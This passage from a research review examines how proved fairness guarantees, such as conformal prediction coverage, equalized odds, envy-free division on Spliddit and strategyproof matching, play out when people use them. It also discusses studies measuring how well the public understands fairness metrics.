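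| Recordings | Marginal | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Equalized | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Recordings | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, equalized coverage produced more disparate impact than marginal coverage. In the photo task, equalized coverage raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people. Marginal coverage raised the odds for every age group, by 6% to 34%.

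Only 91 of the 1,400 test photos showed older people, so each condition produced roughly 160 answers about them, and the 9% fall could be due to chance. The ratio rose in three separate tasks with different participants, which is stronger evidence. However, the tasks were artificial, and the participants were not professionals making decisions that would affect anyone's life.

Everyone who saw sets also learned how often to expect them to contain the right answer. The experiment therefore tested how a proved guarantee changes the help people receive, not whether knowing about the guarantee changes their decisions.

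### Would equal set sizes be fairer?

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the sets. Earlier research found that people answer more accurately when they see smaller sets, especially sets with a single answer. Equalizing coverage tends to shrink the sets for groups that the model already handles well and enlarge them for the others, so the groups with the best predictions also get the most useful help. They recommend equalizing the average size of the sets across groups, or how often the sets contain a single answer.

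They based this advice on correlations across their conditions and did not run a condition designed to equalize set sizes. One result from the biography task also fits the advice poorly. The average-k sets were almost exactly the same size for women and men, yet the ratio was 1.34, the highest in that task.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed up the idea in *Beyond Procedure*, using language models in place of people. They compared five ways of building conformal sets on four datasets, including the three from the original experiment. On every dataset, groups tended to benefit more equally from methods with smaller gaps in set size, and less equally from methods with smaller gaps in coverage. One of the better methods calibrates separately for clusters of answers of similar difficulty, instead of for groups of people.

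The language models ranked marginal and equalized coverage in the same order as people did in all three original tasks, but the effect sizes differed greatly. In the recording task, the best-off group's extra benefit rose from 1% to 28% with people and from 11% to 79% with the language model. In the biography task, it rose from 12% to 33% with people and from 6.9% to 8.1% with the model. Liu and colleagues present their method as a cheap way to decide which human experiments to run. An experiment on equal set sizes would be a good candidate.

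Equal set sizes would also have a drawback, because showing two diagnoses for every patient in the clinic would omit the true one for 17% of older patients and 3% of younger ones. That may be acceptable if doctors often consider diagnoses outside the set. If they rarely do, or if the software forbids it, older patients may be better off with a set of three. The clinic needs to know how its doctors use the sets before it can choose which property to guarantee.

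### How a fair recommendation becomes an unfair decision

The same problem can arise when a system gives a single recommendation. Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, proved that it can happen even when the decision-maker is unprejudiced and makes no mistakes. They considered a system that satisfies equalized odds and a person who sees its output and the subject's group, then makes the decision that best serves some goal. Unless the groups have nearly equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction, for some goals this person does better by treating the groups differently.

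The lender in the earlier example shows why. Its system satisfies equalized odds, but 92% of the approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 77% in group B. Suppose a loan is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 82%, as in Hardt and colleagues' calculations. A loan officer who sees the system's recommendations and cares only about profit would accept every recommendation to approve in group A and reject every one in group B. The lender can forbid officers to consider group membership, but the officers would then have to make some loans they expect to lose money.

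Mistaken beliefs can also undo a fair prediction. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023), a decision-maker starts with a belief about how two groups differ and updates it sensibly after seeing a prediction. Suppose a loan officer thinks that applicants in group A repay 20 percentage points more of their loans than otherwise similar applicants in group B, when the real difference is 5 points. A group-blind system predicts 70% repayment for both. Because the prediction contains no information about how the groups differ, the officer accepts 70% as the average and still expects 80% from A and 60% from B.

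If the system instead gives separate predictions for the two groups, the officer can correct the mistake. In the simplest version of the model, the remaining gap in the officer's estimates is, on average:

gap = (σ²δ + ½nτ²Δ) / (σ² + ½nτ²)

Here δ is the gap the officer originally expected and Δ is the real one. The predictions come from n past loans, half from each group. σ² measures how much individual repayments vary, and τ² measures how unsure the officer is of the original belief. With σ² = 400, τ² = 100 and n = 32, the expected gap falls from 20 points to (400 × 20 + 1,600 × 5) / 2,000 = 8 points. With more data, it approaches the real gap of 5 points. The correction fails if evidence cannot change the officer's belief, and the model does not cover officers who simply prefer to lend to A.

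Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people, who guessed how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for similar people. When the averages combined women and men, participants rated women lower on average, although women had scored higher. When the averages were separate for women and men, the difference in ratings roughly disappeared.

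The researchers call these results preliminary, and the cause differed somewhat from the one in their model. Participants rated women and men with the same age and education about equally, even when the averages were group-blind. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to test scores for each gender, which distorted the overall comparison. The experiment involved no fairness guarantee, but it suggests that removing group information from a system does not ensure that its users treat the groups equally.

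### When people follow only some recommendations

People may also follow a fair system for one group and ignore it for another. Suppose the lender's staff currently approve 70% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 50% of those in group B, and a new system provably approves 80% in both. If the staff follow it only for group A, they will approve 80% and 50%, and the gap will grow from 20 points to 30.

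Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2023) worked out which systems can never widen the gap between groups, whichever recommendations staff follow. For every type of applicant, the system must recommend approving members of the better-off group no more often than staff already approve them, and members of the worse-off group at least as often. The gap in its recommendations must also be no larger than the gap in the staff's own decisions.

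A system that approves 60% of repayers in both groups would meet these conditions, but it would reduce approvals in A. A system that approves 70% in A and 65% in B would also meet them and would not reduce approvals in either group, although on its own it violates equal opportunity. Ge and colleagues prove that in some situations no system can satisfy equal opportunity, be safe from selective use and match the staff's accuracy. In those situations, a lender might reasonably give up equal opportunity in the recommendations to protect applicants from a wider gap in the decisions.

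This guarantee is proved and covers final decisions, which are closer to what applicants care about. However, it ensures only that the gap will not grow, and the lender must know how its staff decide without the system. If its estimates of their approval rates are off by up to one percentage point, the gap could grow by up to four.

Ge and colleagues simulated the effect with sentencing records from Virginia, which introduced a risk score for judges in 2002. They estimated how each of 170 judges decided without the score and when each one followed it, then simulated replacing the score with other systems. A system designed to satisfy equal opportunity made decisions fairer on average but made 14% of the judges less fair. With the system designed for selective use, only two judges became less fair, both slightly. The researchers assumed that judges would follow the new systems in the same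 pattern as the old score, but the theoretical guarantee does not depend on that assumption.

Fairness rules can still improve decisions. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 people to act as employers and choose four of ten candidates, three of them women, for each of three jobs. The profiles came from the freelancing site TaskRabbit. Some participants saw the site's own ranking, and others saw one that a fairness algorithm had adjusted to give women a minimum share of the high positions. With the adjusted ranking, women's share of first choices rose from 10% to 28% for help with moving house, from 16% to 29% for event staffing, and from 21% to 28% for shopping.

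This system was corrected for bias, but the researchers did not tell participants about the fairness rule. The correction had less effect on the full set of four choices, raising the share of women by only three to five percentage points. A random order produced at least half of the increase in women chosen first for every job, so much of the benefit came from removing the site's original ranking. The adjusted ranking seemed to help most when the women's profiles resembled the men's, and less when the men had much more experience. Some participants also applied their own ideas of fairness, deliberately favouring one gender for one job to make up for passing it over for another.

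Human involvement can also make outcomes fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters working alone produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than those of an AI system alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first reviewed the system's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. The study did not involve a fairness guarantee.

### Does showing people a system's bias help?

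A warning about bias might prompt people to correct for it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with parole decisions. They recruited 48 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, and did not require legal expertise. Each participant made decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with AI recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The order varied between participants.

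The researchers built the candidates' profiles from the COMPAS data but changed them so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending. Any consistent difference in how participants treated the groups would therefore come from the participants. The researchers also made the AI recommend parole equally often for people who had reoffended and people who had not, so its advice was useless. The chart showed how large the AI's bias was, which ethnic group it harmed, and how much each fact about the candidates contributed to it. These numbers were simulated, with half of the charts showing high bias and half showing low bias, so participants saw an invented fairness score and not a guarantee.

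For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute gap between groups of candidates on several measures. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Gap between groups of candidates | No AI (8 decisions) | AI (16 decisions) | AI with bias chart (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Share denied parole, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
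| Share denied parole, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Share of non-reoffenders denied parole, by race | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than unaided human judgement. But participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in accuracy between groups when there are fewer decisions. In the unaided condition, each group had four candidates, so one extra mistake changes a group's accuracy by 25 points. Because the researchers used absolute gaps, chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out.

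Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition. An unbiased judge with that accuracy would, by chance, have an average accuracy gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The observed gaps were no larger than these. Daish and colleagues say they simulated this problem beforehand and found no significant effect, but the close match suggests that the number of decisions could explain the whole improvement. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

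The researchers also report that participants became better at deciding whom to deny parole. On average, 45% of the candidates they denied without AI had reoffended, compared with 53% with AI and 63% with the chart. The 45% figure is puzzling because half of the candidates had reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time overall, more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The small number of decisions may again explain the low average, since someone who denies parole only once or twice can easily be wrong every time.

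Participants found the software less usable with the chart. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average usability rating was 76 without AI, 73 with AI and 65 with the chart. They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so many decisions involved a misread chart.

### What if people were told about a guarantee?

Two studies come close to the missing comparison. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) examines how formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified, affects trust and investment behaviour. The software gives automated investment advice, so the proved property is not fairness. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), some participants read that a hiring or bail algorithm was equally likely to recommend people from any demographic group,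 while others read nothing about its decisions. The researchers offered no proof of that statement, and they measured participants' opinions of the algorithm, not decisions made with it.

A direct test would give every participant the same recommendations and vary only whether they came with a proved guarantee, a measured score or neither. It should include some cases where the guarantee's assumptions fail, because a guarantee could make people less watchful. In an experiment with a model biased against women, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that participants who generally trusted AI more made less fair decisions. They were also less likely to notice the bias when it worked indirectly, through a fact associated with gender. The experiment measured participants' existing trust but did not try to change it, so the result does not show that a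 guarantee would have the same effect.

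## Do people accept a provably fair division as fair?

Proved fairness guarantees have already reached the public in fair division, the study of how to share goods, costs or chores among people who value them differently. Ariel Procaccia and his students at Carnegie Mellon University built Spliddit, a free website that divided rent, taxi fares, chores, goods and credit for group projects. It advertised "indisputable fairness guarantees" (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020, *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*), and each of its methods came with a mathematical proof. *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) reports that Spliddit had 40,000 users within five months of its launch. Experiments with Spliddit show how people react to decisions with a proved guarantee, although these decisions divide things rather than predict anyone's behaviour.

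### What the rent guarantee promises

A division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. When housemates split rent, a share is a room together with its price. Spliddit asks each housemate what each room is worth to them, and each person's answers must add up to the total rent.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a rent of 1,000. Ana values the rooms at 600 and 400, and Ben values them at 500 each. Ana takes the first room. Each person's gain is the value they put on their room minus the price they pay for it:

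| Ana pays | Ben pays | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| 550 | 450 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 650 | 350 | −50 | 150 | No, Ana would prefer Ben's room |

Any price from 500 to 600 for Ana's room is envy-free. Below 500, Ben would prefer it to his own. Spliddit chooses the envy-free division that makes the smallest gain as large as possible, so Ana pays 550 and both gain 50. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Ya'akov Gal and colleagues in which people found such divisions significantly fairer than other envy-free ones.

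The proof doesn't account for what each person can afford. Ben's values must add up to 1,000 whatever he earns, so he can't tell the site that he has only 350 to spend. Ana might gladly pay 650 to help him, but the guarantee rules that out because, by her own stated values, she would be better off in his room.

The guarantee also depends on honest answers. If Ben guesses Ana's values and claims the rooms are worth 590 and 410 to him, he will pay 405 instead of 450. If he goes too far and claims 610 and 390, the site will give him the first room for 605, which is 105 more than it is worth to him. He will then envy Ana, who pays 395 for the other room.

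### How people judged Spliddit's divisions

In Lee and Baykal's first study, 55 people in groups of two to five used Spliddit to divide imaginary rent or chores, real snacks, or the credit for winning a real game. Participants rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7. The average was 5.0 for their own share and just under 5 for the group's division as a whole, but 30% rated their own share 4 (the neutral point) or less, and 36% rated the group's division that low. The first study did not compare Spliddit with discussion, although some later accounts describe these participants as having found Spliddit less fair than a discussion.

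In interviews, some participants disagreed with the standard itself. About two thirds thought an even split of money or tasks was essential, even if everyone had received what they preferred. One person was pleased to get more than the others but still called the result unfair. Other participants wanted to give way to people who were older, were short of money or had a good reason for wanting something, but the site had no way to account for this.

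The other problem was that the numbers people entered did not always reflect what they wanted. To divide chores, the site picked one chore at random and asked how many times users would do it to avoid each of the others, or the reverse. People with strong dislikes gave extreme answers, which distorted the division for the whole group. Some, like Ben, tried to outwit the system, with mixed success. A better interface might reduce these errors, but it would not satisfy someone who rejects the fairness standard.

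Lee and Baykal's second study compared Spliddit with discussion. They asked 103 people to divide and then do chores, such as washing dishes and mopping the floor, to prepare a laboratory kitchen for an imaginary party. Sixteen groups entered their preferences privately into Spliddit, which divided the chores, and 17 groups had up to ten minutes to agree on a division through discussion. People rated their own share at 6.0 on average after a discussion and 4.8 after using Spliddit. They also rated the group's division as fairer after a discussion.

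Participants who had volunteered for an unpleasant chore tended to accept it because they had chosen it, and 14 of the 53 people in the discussion groups said they had compromised for the others. But the discussion groups also learned what everyone wanted and could choose their own rule, such as giving each person one long task and one short one. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered most. A useful test would be a version of Spliddit that let people see each other's preferences and choose between several fairness rules.

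People who described themselves as influential in groups rated the group's division much higher after a discussion than after using Spliddit, while less influential people rated the two about equally. One participant who took the lead said this let her pick her own tasks. A housemate who usually loses arguments may have good reason to prefer the algorithm. In the first study, 9 of the 55 participants considered Spliddit fairer because it was objective, and 14 said it could spare people an awkward conversation.

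Lee and Baykal had expected people who knew more about programming to view the algorithm more favourably. If anything, these participants rated their own shares from Spliddit lower, though this could be due to chance.

### Explaining the result and letting people change it

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested two possible remedies, explaining the division and letting people change it. They asked 71 people in 23 groups to divide snacks and drinks with Spliddit, and participants kept what they received. After seeing the result, participants read a step-by-step explanation of the fairness rule and saw a table of everyone's preferences and shares. They then tried out changes individually before discussing the division as a group, which could change it. They rated the division's fairness after each stage.

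The researchers reported separate averages for people who had rated the first result 6 or 7 and people who had rated it lower. Weighting these by the number of people in each category gives the averages for all participants:

| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | First result | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, all 71 people | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Own share, 44 who first rated it 6 or 7 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
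| Own share, 27 who first rated it lower | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Group's division, all 71 people | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Group's division, 28 who first rated it 6 or 7 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Group's division, 43 who first rated it lower | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The explanation hardly changed the average ratings. High ratings fell and low ratings rose, but this tends to happen when people answer the same question twice, because some extreme first answers are partly accidental. The interviews are better evidence that the explanation had real effects in both directions. One woman had wondered whether her partner gave her most of the items because of her sex, until she saw from the table that he wanted only a few of them. Others had been content with their share until they saw that someone else had received far less. Eight people objected to the rule once they understood it, including one who wanted to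 narrow the gap between the best-off and worst-off even if everyone's total fell.

Lee and colleagues conclude that explaining the rule on its own did not make results seem fairer. They base this on the interviews, since participants took no survey between reading about the rule and seeing the table.

Ratings rose clearly after the last stage, even though only five of the 23 groups changed anything. Some people tried other divisions and found that they could not help one person without hurting another. In discussion, people also gave reasons that a number could not express, such as one participant's wish to have a particular item for her flight. But every group went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage combined experimenting, talking and the power to change the result, so any of these might have raised the ratings. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2023) raise another possibility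 in *Hide, Not Seek*, which is that people overvalue things they have helped to make.

The table also had some unwelcome effects. Twelve people came to blame bad results on participants' inputs instead of the algorithm. In one group, two people agreed that one would give the other an item, but the group kept the original division after a third person pointed out how much this would lower the giver's score. Lee and colleagues warn that letting people explore alternatives could create an illusion of fairness if the tool makes the problem look harder than it is.

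### Which divisions seem fair?

Rent is easy to divide because prices can make up for differences between rooms. If two heirs inherit only a piano and refuse to sell it, no division is envy-free. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker standards. A division is envy-free up to one good if any envy would disappear after removing one item from the envied person's share. Giving the piano to one heir and nothing to the other meets this standard, which suggests it can guarantee little. Another approach is to hide a few items so that nobody envies what they can see.

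The 2023 experiment recruited 360 people online to compare these standards. Each played a pirate who could keep a share of treasure or swap it for another pirate's. When another share was worth more, people who could see only part of the treasure swapped about a third as often as people who could see all of it. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that withholding information makes divisions seem fairer. It did not make anyone's share more valuable. A simpler explanation for the result is that participants, who could earn a bonus for collecting valuable treasure, did not know which share was best and kept the one they had.

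In the 2025 experiment, 150 people judged shares of ten items divided among four pirates. The researchers compared envy-free divisions with proportional ones, in which each person receives at least a quarter of the total value by their own estimate. Every envy-free division in the experiment was also proportional, but not every proportional division was envy-free. When people could swap, they kept envy-free shares significantly more often than proportional ones, as expected, since somebody with nothing to envy has no reason to swap. Whether people found their share acceptable did not differ significantly between the two standards.

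People were also more likely to call their share acceptable if they could see what everyone had received, but less likely if they could also see how much the others valued it. This fits the mixed reactions to Lee and colleagues' table, which showed both.

Participants accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares that fell short of a quarter by less than the value of one item. The difference was not significant, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the weaker standard may be more useful in practice because a division that meets it always exists. But each version of the experiment had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference of this size. The treasure was imaginary, and everyone received one dollar whatever they answered.

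All these standards compare what a person receives with that person's own valuations. People may care more about whether everyone does equally well. *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) cites bargaining experiments by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which equality mattered most and envy-freeness was secondary. Someone can therefore envy nobody and still think a division is unfair to others, like the participant who got more than the rest.

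### The case for the guarantees

Supporters can reply that people chose to use Spliddit and that some asked its team for more help. An official from one of California's largest school districts wanted help allocating unused public school classrooms to charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah describe the method they developed, which uses a lottery to make the worst-off school as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. They proved that it is envy-free and proportional, and that no group of schools can gain by misreporting what it needs, which removes the temptation that Ben faced. They also proved that it always fills at least a quarter as many classrooms as any allocation could.

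A proof may be especially valuable to an official who has to defend a decision to competing schools. Chen and colleagues present the case as a sign that the public is interested in provable fairness. The case shows that an institution wanted such a guarantee, but not whether the schools considered the results fair. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) reports that US school districts had practical difficulties using matching algorithms to assign students to schools, although the designers had aimed for transparency, equity and community.

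### From sharing goods to predicting behaviour

Lee and colleagues doubt that their findings apply to models whose workings people cannot follow, such as neural networks. They think the findings could apply to simpler models with guaranteed fairness properties, but note that people would also have to understand the uncertainty in a prediction.

Equal opportunity is also much harder for people to check for themselves. Ana can confirm that her division is envy-free by comparing two rooms and their prices, but a refused loan applicant would need to know approval rates across whole groups. The lender in the earlier example satisfied equal opportunity exactly while refusing 12 people in group A who would have repaid. Each of them could reasonably envy an approved applicant who later defaulted.

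Applicants also have less power than Spliddit's users, who enter their own preferences and, as Lee and Baykal point out, are among the decision-makers. A lender can't let applicants overturn refusals as freely as housemates swap snacks, because the lender would bear the losses. It could offer an appeal, or let applicants' representatives help set the criterion. Either might make the procedure seem fairer, but these experiments tested neither.

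People may be less likely to see an algorithm as fair when it judges a person. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, summarised by Hosseini and colleagues, participants considered algorithms less fair than human managers at hiring and evaluating workers, but not at assigning work. People might therefore initially distrust a guarantee for a hiring or lending model more than they distrusted Spliddit.

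Disagreement about the standard probably does carry over to automated decisions. Many of Spliddit's users rejected its idea of fairness even though they had entered their own preferences and the guarantee covered their own share. A loan applicant who thinks equal opportunity is the wrong criterion has even less reason to be persuaded by a proof that the lender meets it.

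## How is understanding measured, and how much do people understand?

After people used Spliddit, Lee, Jain and colleagues explained its fairness rule to them, and eight objected to the rule once they understood it. Anyone who asks people what they think of a guarantee therefore needs to check whether they understand it. Researchers distinguish objective understanding, what a person gets right when tested, from subjective understanding, how well the person believes they understand.

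### Four ways to test understanding

Suppose the lender tells applicants that it follows equal opportunity, so that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in groups A and B. A researcher could check their understanding in four ways:

| Type of test | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which applicants does the rule compare? | Whether the person can use the rule |
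| Prediction | If more people in A would repay, must the lender still approve the same share of all applicants in each group? (No) | Lucky guesses |
| Explanation | Describe the rule in your own words. | What people know but don't write down |
| Self-rating | How confident are you that you understand the rule? | Mistakes the person is unaware of |

People may remember an explanation without being able to work out what follows from it. *You do understand that people don't trust technology? (2026)* reports a survey about trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that keep data away from the rest of the machine. Participants got 86.5% of the first five true/false questions right, but 71.5% of the last five. The researchers suggest that the first five needed only recall while the last five required inference, though they also considered whether people find a technology's limitations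 harder to grasp than its features.

Guessing is a problem for any test with fixed answers. On ten true/false questions, someone who knows nothing will get five right on average and has a 17% chance of getting seven or more. Open questions avoid this but have their own problems. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 70 people about the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Forty people chose the right meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from a list, but 16 of those 40 scored nothing when they had to explain the impact ratio in their own words, even though the list was still on the screen.

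Some of the 16 had probably guessed, but others may not have wanted to write an explanation. Conversely, 11 of the 30 people who missed the multiple-choice question got full marks for their explanation. To get full marks, they only had to write that the metric concerns groups and compares each with the most privileged one, which someone can know without knowing what 0.75 means.

An interviewer can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 30 people about a system that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. Participants explained the system in their own words, completed tasks and discussed whether it was fair. The researchers looked for six signs of understanding from education research: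 explaining, interpreting, applying, taking perspective, empathising and reflecting on one's own beliefs. Such interviews take time, which is one reason studies with hundreds of participants mostly use questions with fixed answers.

Self-ratings are quick to collect, and researchers can make them more informative by asking people what they find difficult. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension (2020)*, participants who rated a description low for clarity highlighted the words or sentences they found difficult. These highlights help writers improve the description, but they cannot identify sentences that people confidently misread.

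### Can people apply a fairness rule?

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) was the first careful attempt to measure how well the public understands fairness criteria. The study described each criterion as a rule that a hiring manager had to follow, without mentioning algorithms. Under demographic parity, for example, women's share of the job offers had to match their share of the applicants. Participants saw no proofs or measured scores, so the study tested only whether they understood the rule itself, which is the most basic thing someone judging a guarantee would need to know.

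In the first of two online surveys, 147 US adults answered nine questions about demographic parity. Two were multiple choice and seven had two possible answers. One asked whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because the most qualified applicants may not include the required share of each group. The average score was 6.2 out of 9, whereas someone guessing would get about 4.

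The researchers then checked whether the score measured understanding. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people who do well on one question also do well on the others, was 0.71. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. People who explained the rule correctly in their own words scored 7.7 on average, compared with 4.2 for those who explained it incorrectly. More confident people also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

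A test like this can mismeasure understanding if people answer according to their own idea of fairness. In the first survey, 57 people admitted doing so at least some of the time, and they scored more than two points lower than those who used only the rule. Saha and colleagues conclude that most of the 57 had not understood the rule, rather than understood and rejected it, because they were also worse at explaining it and less likely to dislike it.

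The second survey randomly assigned each of 349 people one of four rules and added pictures to the explanations. Two of the rules were versions of equal opportunity. The false-negative version required the manager to reject qualified men and women at the same rate, and the false-positive version required hiring unqualified men and women at the same rate.

This time the nine questions worked less well. Alpha was only 0.38 for all participants together, so the researchers dropped the questions that did not fit with the rest, separately for each rule. They then expressed each person's score as a percentage of the remaining questions:

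| Rule | Alpha before dropping questions | Questions kept | Score compared with demographic parity, allowing for education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.64 | 7 | – |
| Equalized odds | 0.62 | 8 | 8 points lower |
| Equal opportunity, false positives | 0.49 | 7 | 5 points lower |
| Equal opportunity, false negatives | 0.39 | 4 | 11 points lower |

Only the 11-point difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even that difference is uncertain, because the two scores come from different sets of questions, one of four and one of seven. But participants' comments also suggest the false-negative rule was confusing. Several could not see why a manager would turn down qualified candidates.

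The wording may be part of the problem. The lender in the earlier example approves 80% of repayers in both groups, which is the same as refusing 20%. "Qualified men and women have the same chance of an offer" may be easier to follow than a rule about turning qualified people away, but Saha and colleagues did not test the positive wording. Anyone consulting the public on equal opportunity could easily test both wordings.

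The average score in the second survey was 53%. A person guessing on all nine original questions would get about 45%, so many participants had learned little from the explanation. Participants with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school. Since 43% of the sample had such a degree, compared with 29% of US adults, the general public would probably do worse. Saha and colleagues expect biased systems to harm less educated people most, and worry that these people may also find it hardest to argue for their own interests.

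People who understood the rule less also objected to it less. In the first survey, people who disagreed with the rule had an average comprehension score of 7.0 out of 9, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. The researchers suggest that people who understand a rule can see what is lost by following it, and warn that problems may go uncorrected if those who don't understand fail to protest. However, the relationship was very weak in the second survey, with a correlation of 0.11. It might also arise because better-educated people are more critical, or because confused people tend to click "agree". A lack of complaints is therefore not good evidence that applicants have understood and accepted a lender's criterion.

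### Finding bias without understanding the metrics

Verheyden and colleagues studied a more realistic task. They worked with human resources (HR) staff to design FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to job-seekers. It shows four metrics for each group: the group's rate of suggestions compared with the average, the impact ratio, consistency and counterfactual fairness. Users set each metric's weight in an overall fairness score. The metrics are bias-test results and don't prove anything about future cases. The 10,000 candidates were invented, and the researchers built in disadvantages for women, people aged 54 or over and people who did not speak the local language.

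They recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job-seekers online. After a tutorial, participants took a test of objective understanding, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and took the same test again. The test had nine items worth 12.5 points. Recall made up 16% of the marks, prediction 36% and explanation 48%. One prediction question asked what would happen to the overall score if a group's rate of suggestions fell from 1.3 points above the average to 20 points below it. (It would fall.)

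The median score rose from 39.6% before using the dashboard to 43.2% afterwards, less than half a point out of 12.5. The improvement was statistically significant, but the study had no comparison group, so some of it may have come from seeing the questions twice. However, participants took the tutorial before the first test, so the improvement does not include anything they learned from it.

People could have scored low even if they understood fairness metrics, because only 16% of the marks were for defining metrics, while 72% involved the overall score, which is specific to this dashboard. Someone who understood the impact ratio could still lose marks for not knowing how the dashboard combined it with the other three metrics.

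Participants did better at finding bias. They chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and tried to name the group that was worst off. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group and 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women". Only four of the other 14 clearly named a wrong group. Scores on the understanding test did not predict who would succeed. Those who succeeded tended to be younger and to spend longer on the tasks.

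This task was easy because the dashboard's main page showed which groups scored worst. Participants could find the answer without knowing what any of the metrics meant. That may be enough for an employee whose job is to report problems, but someone who has to choose between metrics must know what each one would require of the employer.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they felt they understood correlated only 0.26 with their test scores after using the dashboard, but 0.51 with how familiar they said they were with fairness metrics. People who found the tasks demanding felt they understood less, although their test scores were not significantly lower. One confident participant justified an answer by writing "because it is very clear", while some who gave good answers doubted themselves.

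Comparing 0.51 with 0.26 is a little unfair to the participants, because familiarity, like confidence, was a self-rating. It was based on how comfortable people felt with fairness metrics, so anyone who tends to rate themselves highly would do so on both questions. The correlation of 0.26 does not have this problem, and it is low enough to make confidence a poor substitute for a test. Saha and colleagues' second survey found no relationship between confidence and comprehension.

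HR employees did not score significantly higher than job-seekers, so an employer can't assume that its staff understand the metrics better than applicants do. Even specialists can get the metrics wrong. Verheyden and colleagues explain that an impact ratio below 0.8 usually counts as a sign of discrimination, so a higher ratio is fairer. But their later example of a misunderstanding is the belief that a high impact ratio means the algorithm is fair.

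### Knowing how a method works and knowing what it guarantees

Neither of these studies tested whether people understood a proof. The best evidence on that comes from economics. Many school and hospital admission systems use deferred acceptance to match people with places. Each applicant ranks the schools and applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A school can drop someone it has provisionally accepted if an applicant with higher priority applies later. The process ends when nobody has any more applications to make.

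Economists have proved that this method is strategyproof, meaning that no applicant can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a girl prefers school X but thinks she has a better chance at school Y. Ranking X first doesn't hurt her chances at Y, because if X rejects her, she can still apply to Y with the same priority as if she had ranked it first. If she doesn't know this, she may rank Y first to be safe and give up a place at X that she could have had.

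*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 542 people understood this guarantee. About half were Cornell University students and the rest came from an online panel. Each participant competed with three computerised players for four prizes of different values. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five descriptions, gave them training exercises, had them play ten rounds for money and then asked 18 questions about strategyproofness. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers, so they had more reason to concentrate than in an ordinary survey.

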